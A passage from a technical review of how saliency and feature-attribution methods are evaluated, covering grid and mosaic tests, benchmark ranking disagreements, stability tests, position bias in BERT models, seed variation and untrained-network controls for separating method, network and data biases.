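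Z-plus can do well on a grid test even though its maps barely depend on the category, because the test measures only shifts of credit between broad areas. Sixt and colleagues found that such shifts were still possible on VGG-16. Rao and colleagues also show that rewriting a network without changing its outputs can make LRP give high credit to pixels that have no influence, so a near-perfect DiFull score holds only for the version of the network tested.

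### What a grid cannot detect

A grid score adds up the credit within each cell, so it doesn't measure bias inside a cell. A method could ignore every dark pixel in the correct photograph and still score 100%. DiFull also processes each photograph with its own padding, so any fading of credit toward the border repeats inside every cell without affecting the score. Rao and colleagues therefore describe DiFull as a coarse check that a good method must pass, but passing it does not prove that a method is good.

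They also sort the maps from the whole dataset by score, divide them into six groups, with small groups for the best and worst cases, and average each group. This can reveal patterns that are not visible in a few chosen examples. For RISE, about half the maps placed credit well and the rest were noisy. These averages use targets in the top left cell, so a method with a fixed bias towards the top left would look accurate.

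The arrangement of the pictures can also affect the score. In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) built mosaics with two photographs of the target category and two of others, so the chance score is 50%. They tested Grad-CAM with VGG16 on cats and dogs, using 2,812 mosaics for each arrangement. Scores tended to be higher when the two cats were adjacent than when they were diagonally opposite. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM's coarse maps spill over the borders between photographs, and the cats share two borders with dogs when adjacent but four when diagonal.

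Across several networks and datasets, Arias-Duart and colleagues found LRP and Grad-CAM consistently reliable, while SmoothGrad and integrated gradients produced similar maps whatever the category. The blurring experiment suggests that integrated gradients maps may still contain information about the category that a test of positive credit cannot separate from noise.

### Rankings that change with the test

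In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues introduced Meta-Rank, a benchmark that compares eight methods in 26 settings. The settings combine six convolutional networks, four image collections and two orders of removing pixels, most important first or least important first. They called two rankings strongly correlated if the rank correlation was above 0.8.

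Only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks and 5 of 18 between image collections passed this threshold. None of the 9 comparisons between the two orders of removal did. But rankings hardly changed between later stages of the same training run, so the disagreements are unlikely to be just noise.

Improved removal tests did not solve the problem. ROAR retrains the network on images with pixels removed, so the holes are no longer unfamiliar, but the shape of the holes can reveal the category. ROAD fills each hole with a noisy mixture of its surroundings to make the shape less visible. When Duan and colleagues ran ROAD in four settings, no two rankings of the attribution methods were strongly correlated.

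The top three methods on Meta-Rank's combined list are gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. All three multiply by a pixel's difference from a baseline. If the test fills removed pixels with that baseline, it favours these methods for the reason shown in the two-pixel example. Averaging over more settings cannot cancel a bias that they all share, although Duan and colleagues expect a wider variety to neutralise missingness bias.

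Klein, Lüth and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, using LATEC, a benchmark that covers 17 methods and 20 measures. Eleven of the measures test faithfulness, meaning how well a map reflects the network's behaviour. On images, agreement between the faithfulness measures on a method's rank was significantly better than chance in only 44% of cases. Guided backpropagation ranked first on two of them and last on ROAD.

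LATEC also includes measures of how simple a map is. These treat every pixel separately and so favour maps that put credit on a few scattered pixels. LRP scored as the simplest method, while Grad-CAM's smooth patches scored as complex, a result Klein and colleagues themselves find counter-intuitive.

Unlike Duan and colleagues, they found that rankings mostly carry over between networks and datasets, with Grad-CAM, its relatives and LRP as the main exceptions. The difference may be partly due to the tests, since Meta-Rank uses only pixel removal.

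The 2026 workshop benchmark again found that the best method depends on the network. Across all its datasets, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. Its averages need caution because two of its six measures have identical values throughout the published tables, so the same result counts twice. Counting it once moves Grad-CAM from second place to a tie for third on ImageNet with ResNet-50. The main paper and the supplement also give different average ranks for the same method and network, such as 2.67 and 4.50 for Grad-CAM.

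### Stable maps can be wrong

Stability tests measure how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS), Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) rotated images by 15 degrees, shifted them by 20 pixels, brightened them, added noise or compressed them. They compared the maps before and after using three measures of similarity, then averaged the results into a score where 1 means no change. They tested four methods on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer.

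They counted only pairs of images for which the network predicted the same category, since a map should change when the prediction does. Without this filter, up to 99% of the pairs in some CIFAR-10 and COCO settings would have compared maps for different predictions. They had not fine-tuned the networks for either dataset. On ImageNet, they report that the prediction stayed the same for 63% of pairs. This conflicts with the highest rates they list for the five changes, which average only 41%.

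On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.72, integrated gradients 0.46, GradientSHAP 0.43 and LIME 0.33. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that stability depends more on the method than on the network. The methods ranked in the same order on all three datasets, but the comparison between networks is less reliable because the lowest score they report for Grad-CAM with any network on ImageNet, 0.79, is above its reported average.

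FASS does not move the second map back into place after shifting or rotating the image. If the image shifts 20 pixels to the right, a correct map shifts with it and therefore loses points. If the map's brightest area is only 10 pixels wide, the old and new areas do not overlap. Grad-CAM's maps have cells 32 pixels wide on most of these networks, so the same shift changes them less. A map that always highlights the centre would get a perfect score because it would not change.

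Other results also show that a stable method can be inaccurate. On ResNet-50, Kowsar and colleagues found occlusion the most stable of the 11 methods under small amounts of noise, but the worst at predicting how such noise would change the output. SmoothGrad was the least stable and the best at predicting the change, although the differences in prediction error were small. Stability tests can also rank the same method differently. LATEC ranks expected gradients, another name for GradientSHAP, as the most stable of its 17 methods on images, while FASS ranks it third of four. FASS used a single baseline of zeros for this method, which may contribute to the difference.

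### The score of a map that always highlights the centre

A fixed central blob contains no information about the network, so its score on each test shows how far that test would tolerate centre bias. The box-overlap entry is the result Nourelahi and colleagues cite, and the other entries follow from how the tests work.

| Test | Score of a fixed central blob |
|---|---|
| Pointing game | Correct whenever the object's box contains the centre |
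| Box overlap on ImageNet | About 52% |
| Insertion and deletion | Probably better than a random order if subjects are centred |
| 2 by 2 grid, target in every cell equally often | 25%, the level of chance |
| Mosaic with two target photographs, placed at random | 50%, the level of chance |
| Stability | Perfect |

Only the grid and mosaic tests would detect the blob, and a method with some bias can still score well on them. If a method places a fraction $\lambda$ of its positive credit in a fixed pattern and the rest entirely in the right cell, its average grid score is $1-0.75\lambda$. A method can therefore score 85% while placing a fifth of its positive credit in a pattern unrelated to the image.

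## How can one tell whether the method, the network or the data favours a region?

A grid of photographs can show that a map favours one place, but the method, the network or the training data could each be the cause. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to change one and keep the others fixed. Kamp and colleagues came closest to separating them cleanly, using text instead of images.

They used strings of random tokens with random labels, which rules out the data as a cause. They applied six methods to ten copies each of BERT and ModernBERT: LIME, a version of SHAP that hides tokens in groups (PartSHAP), and the gradient and integrated gradients, each with and without multiplying by the input. For every string, they recorded which position had the highest score.

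### Measuring the distance between two distributions

All their measures use the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with the midpoint $M_i = (P_i+Q_i)/2$, it is

$$D(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}.$$

The measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Comparing the ten copies of a model in pairs shows how much the random seed matters. Comparing the pooled results of all ten with an even spread shows the total bias. Comparing one method's pooled results with those of the other five on the same model shows how unusual that method is.

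The distance also works for images. Suppose an image has four cells, and the highest score falls in the top left cell 40% of the time and in each of the others 20% of the time. The midpoint between this and an even spread is 32.5% for the top left cell and 22.5% for each of the others. The two sums are 0.0179 and 0.0194. Half their total is 0.0186, and the distance is the square root of this, about 0.14.

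Whether a distance of 0.14 from an even spread indicates bias depends on the number of images. An unbiased method would typically produce a distance of about 0.14 by chance with 25 images, and about 0.02 with 1,000. The distance also depends on the number of cells. If every top score fell in the same cell, it would be 0.74 with four cells and 0.92 with the 20 positions of the text experiment.

### What the text experiment separates

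The table gives the distance from an even spread over positions. The "nouns" strings contain only "table", "the" and periods. The "marks" strings contain punctuation marks, each used once.

| Method | Nouns, BERT | Nouns, ModernBERT | Periods and commas, BERT | Periods and commas, ModernBERT | Marks, BERT | Marks, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartSHAP | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
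| LIME | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, without input | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients, with input | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

On periods and commas, the two models have the same average, but the methods differ widely. The plain gradient's distance of 0.66 on ModernBERT is what would result if about three quarters of the top scores fell on one position and the rest were spread evenly. The favoured position was the first token. On the punctuation marks, the model matters more, since the lowest figure for BERT is more than twice the highest for ModernBERT.

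Kamp and colleagues expect the bias to come from the methods, not the models, because a bias in the model alone would appear in all six methods. The results for punctuation marks are hard to reconcile with this, because all six methods changed together when the model changed. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. A model might react strongly to a tiny change in the first token but hardly at all to its removal, and then the plain gradient and LIME would both be right. Replacing the token at each position in turn and recording how much the output changes would test this directly.

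In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the other five was also the furthest from an even spread. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an unusual explanation is more likely to be unreliable. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because when five methods are nearly even, a sixth that differs greatly from them must be uneven. If all six favoured the first token equally, none would stand out.

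ModernBERT had less position bias on average but more lexical bias, which is a preference for particular tokens wherever they occur. Its average lexical distances were 0.15, 0.06 and 0.29 on the three datasets, compared with 0.05, 0.04 and 0.19 for BERT. Recording only the top token partly forces this trade-off. For example, on the punctuation marks, a method that always chose the opening bracket would have a large lexical bias and no position bias, because the bracket is equally likely to appear anywhere in the string.

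The average position distance between two copies was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, about as large as many of the biases in the table, so two copies of a model can favour quite different positions. The copies shared the same pretrained weights, so a preference acquired in pretraining would appear in all ten. Comparing copies trained with different seeds therefore could not distinguish such a preference from a bias of the method.

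### A task the models could learn

In the experiment on causal statements, each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal. BERT and ModernBERT both learned this task almost perfectly. On BERT, the top score fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in the non-causal texts. ModernBERT's distances were only 0.01 to 0.03 in the non-causal texts, but ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with PartSHAP in the causal texts.

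The plain gradient was the most biased method in most of the random-string tests, but on the causal texts the most biased methods were integrated gradients for BERT and PartSHAP for ModernBERT. A ranking of methods from random strings therefore may not hold once the model has learned something.

Kamp and colleagues also checked whether two common faithfulness tests would detect the plain gradient's bias on the punctuation marks. Sufficiency compares the prediction for the whole string with the prediction for the top token alone, and comprehensiveness compares it with the prediction for the string without that token. Both scores were close to zero for every method, so neither test distinguished the plain gradient from the others. Kamp and colleagues conclude that these tests are unsuitable for a model that has not learned its task.

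The random labels may hide a real effect, because the tests average the change in the probability of the correct label. Suppose removing the first token always raises the probability of label 1 by 0.2. Half the strings have label 1 and half have label 0, so the changes of +0.2 and −0.2 average to zero. Averaging the size of each change would avoid this.

### Dividing an excess into shares

For images, three measurements can divide an excess among the method, the training data and the rest. Cut each test image into nine equal cells, so that an even spread would give the centre cell 11% of the credit. Then measure the centre's share in three ways:

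- the attribution map's share, $a$
- the share according to the cells' Shapley values for the same network, $r$
- the share according to the Shapley values for a network retrained on objects spread evenly over the image, $r'$

With nine cells, exact Shapley values take only $2^9 = 512$ network runs per image. If $u$ is the even share, then

$$a-u=(a-r)+(r-r')+(r'-u).$$

Suppose the map gives the centre 30% of the credit, the Shapley values give it 22%, and the Shapley values of the retrained network give it 15%. The method then accounts for 8 of the 19 percentage points above the 11% baseline, the placement of objects in the training data accounts for 7, and the network's design and anything else the two networks share account for the other 4. The test images must also contain objects in every position equally often, or they will account for part of those 4 points.

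The shares depend on the order in which the changes are made. The same method might add 8 points on the original network and 3 on the retrained one. The plain gradient's different results on BERT and ModernBERT suggest that a method's effect can vary with the network in this way. The shares also depend on how the Shapley calculation hides a cell, because any effect of the mask itself would be counted as part of the network's preference.

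This calculation needs a second trained network, so cheaper controls should come first. The table lists what each one isolates.

| Control | What stays fixed | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Average the maps over many images | Method and network | Preferences shared by many images |
| Move or flip the object | Method and network | The part of the map that stays in place |
| Randomise the weights | Method, design and images | The effect of training |
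| Retrain with new seeds | Method, design and training data | Accidents of one training run |
| Change the baseline or mask | Network and the rest of the method | The effect of the fill |
| Swap the method | Network and images | Differences between methods |
| Swap the network | Method and images | Differences between networks |
| Build a dead zone | Method | Credit that must be an error |

If an excess survives a change to the method, network or data, what changed was not necessary for it. If the excess disappears, what changed was necessary, but perhaps only in combination with something else. For example, centre bias in an untrained network disappears with a different network design, but it also disappears if the reader averages signed gradients instead of their magnitudes.

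### Moving and flipping the picture

Suppose a map is the sum of a part $c$ that follows the content and a fixed pattern $p$. Flipping the image left to right, computing the map and flipping the map back gives $c + Fp$, where $Fp$ is the flipped pattern. Subtracting this from the original map removes the content and leaves

$$(c+p)-(c+Fp)=p-Fp.$$

The difference $p-Fp$ between a pattern $p$ and its left-right flip $Fp$ shows whether the method or network favours the left or the right. It cannot detect centre bias, because a pattern that fades equally toward both sides is unchanged by the flip, so the difference is zero.

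Shifting the image and moving the map back can reveal centre bias, because the fade no longer lines up with the fade in the original map. But a shift by a whole number of grid periods hides a grid, so moving the image by 32 pixels would miss patterns that repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels. Testing for a stride grid or a vision transformer's patch grid needs smaller shifts, such as 1 or 5 pixels.

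The sum is only an approximation. If a network responds less to objects at the edge, as the traffic-light detector did in its blind spot, the content part becomes weaker there. Recording the category's score before and after the move helps to detect this. If the score falls along with the attribution, the network may be the cause. The Center-Shift Index of *When Random Saliency Looks Trained* uses the same kind of move.

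### Why subtracting an untrained map does not correct the bias

An untrained network may already produce a map with a bright centre. Subtracting this map from the trained network's map isolates what the network learned only if training simply added a new pattern to the old one.

In the earlier example of a network with zero padding, the typical size of an untrained derivative was 5 at the corner and 9 in the centre. If training makes the network equally sensitive everywhere, the correct map might be 7 at both places. Subtracting the untrained values would then give 2 at the corner and −2 in the centre. This creates a bias against the centre that the trained map did not have.

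The scale of an untrained map is also arbitrary. In a ReLU network with ten layers and no biases or normalisation, doubling every weight multiplies the gradient by 1,024 without changing the ranking of the categories. The analyst has to choose how to scale the two maps, and that choice determines how much the subtraction removes.

A map from an untrained network can also highlight the correct object. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. An untrained network that preserves the input's structure may therefore highlight the digit, as may a trained network that recognises it. Subtracting the untrained network's map from the trained network's map would then remove correct credit from the digit.

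They describe the problem in causal terms. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses, so it can distort a comparison between trained and untrained networks. Their remedy is to compare the two over several tasks. If $S(x;M_t)$ is the map of a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x;M')$ is the map of an untrained one, the effect of training for an image $x$ is

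$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\bigl(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\bigr)\Pr(t\mid x).$$

The subtraction here measures how much training changes the map. It does not produce a corrected map.

To make the maps differ, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the most visible object was not always the relevant one. In one task, they joined two small photographs in random order, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name only the object from one group of categories. In their examples, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph after fine-tuning, while an untrained network's maps covered both photographs.

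They conclude that guided backpropagation's failure on the parameter-randomisation test may be partly due to the choice of images. Their evidence is a set of example maps and does not measure how much credit each photograph received. These experiments changed the network, so they also do not address the finding that guided maps change little between categories for the same trained network.

Binder and colleagues give another reason why maps from trained and randomised networks look alike. ReLU networks have many redundant positive paths between neighbouring layers, so randomising the weights may leave the strongest activations in much the same places. Random inputs remove this effect of the photograph, so they are better for isolating a bias that comes from the design.

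### Untrained networks as a statistical test

An untrained network is more useful for testing whether a result needs training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes repeating the whole analysis on $B$ networks with random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the result for the trained network and $T_b$ the result for random network $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of networks with }T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B+1}.$$

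For centre bias, $T$ could be the average share of credit in the centre cell. Suppose it is 30% for the trained network, and 3 of 20 random networks reach 30%. The p-value is then $4/21$, or 0.19, so the design alone could plausibly produce a centre share this large. The map may still be badly biased, because the test only compares the trained network with untrained ones. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

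In the paper's tests on film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the randomised copies. Comparing an attribution map with an even spread could similarly overstate what a network has learned.

Besides random weights, the paper suggests randomising a single block, shuffling the training labels or using partly trained networks as comparisons. For region bias, partly trained networks could show when in training a preference appears. Shuffling the labels would leave the photographs and their layout unchanged but break their link to the categories, so a centre preference that remained would not depend on learning the correct categories.

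Testing many places at once creates false discoveries. A vision transformer with 196 patches would have about ten patches with p-values below 0.05 even if none had a real excess. A simple correction is to divide the 0.05 threshold by 196, but reaching a p-value that small would take at least 3,919 random networks. It is more practical to choose a few regions in advance, such as the centre cell and the four corners.

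### How much the seed contributes

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of each network from different random weights. They averaged the maps for each image and divided the norm of the average $\mu$ by the norm of the pixels' standard deviations $\sigma$:

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}.$$

A ratio below 1 means that the differences between copies are larger than what the copies share. The table gives the averages for ImageNette.

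| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

If the ratio is $q$, the part common to all copies makes up $q^2/(1+q^2)$ of the maps' average squared norm. On ResNet18, this share is about 26% for the plain gradient, 13% for SHAP and 85% for Grad-CAM. The ResNet18 copies had nearly equal accuracies, between 87.4% and 89.1%, so accuracy does not reveal these differences.

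In small test networks, adding filters to each layer raised the ratio, while adding layers, ReLUs or max pooling lowered it. Starting every ResNet18 from the same weights raised the plain gradient's ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random choice of training batches also contributes.

The ratio measures how consistent a method is across networks, not whether it is correct. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method that accurately picks out the features one network uses may vary more between networks, which would lower its ratio. A fixed central blob would have an infinite ratio because it never varies. Averaging over 30 copies improves the ratio by a factor of about 5.5 but does not remove any centre bias or stride grid that the copies share.

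Single maps can also vary while averages over regions stay stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares the regional attribution of networks trained on differently biased data. For both ResNet50 and InceptionV3, the main correlations it reports between networks hardly changed with the random seed. Regional averages over many images are therefore a better basis for comparing training datasets than individual heatmaps.

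### Different networks, different maps

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared variation within and between network designs. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that people had rated for how authentic they looked. They kept six pretrained networks fixed, trained a small prediction module on top of each one ten times, and compared the resulting maps for the same image.

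Between networks of the same design, the average correlation between Grad-CAM maps was 0.99 for four designs, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. For LIME it ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. Between networks of different designs, the correlations were at best moderate for Grad-CAM and low for LIME. For a third method, which covers small squares of several sizes, the correlations between designs were close to zero, except for 0.35 between VGG16 and VGG19.

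Because the networks were fixed, the maps within a design look more stable than they would after full retraining. Only the added module and the selection of training images changed, so all ten Grad-CAM maps combined the same feature maps. Woerl and colleagues retrained everything and found much more variation. The comparison between designs is also uneven. It averaged ten maps per design for Grad-CAM but used only one for the square-covering method, so the square-covering result includes more random variation.

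Maps that differ between networks can also each be correct. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the effect of image quality, the two VGG networks' predictions had almost no remaining connection with authenticity, while those of the other four networks still had a modest one. The VGG networks' unusual maps may therefore reflect what those networks used. As with the parameter-randomisation test, weak pixel-by-pixel agreement between maps does not rule out a shared centre bias.

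A full comparison would run every method on every network, as in the text experiment, and repeat this with several fills. If only one method's maps favour the border on every network, the method is a likely cause. If every method's map changes when the network does, the network probably matters. If one method favours the border on only one network, the method and the network are acting together. It is important to vary the fill first for LIME, because its ResNet-50 maps hardly agreed between mask colours.

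### Regions that cannot matter

Any attribution in a dead zone, which the network cannot use, must come from the method, as it did for Grad-CAM in the masked VGG16. This test does not explain excess attribution in regions the network can use.

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar but less strict test on language models. They hid a relevant passage in a long text and found that the seven attribution methods they tested also gave credit to text that was irrelevant to the answer. The test is less strict because a language model can react to irrelevant text, unlike the masked VGG16, which cannot react to its dead zone. Replacing the surrounding text and checking whether the answer's probability changes would show whether some of that credit was deserved.
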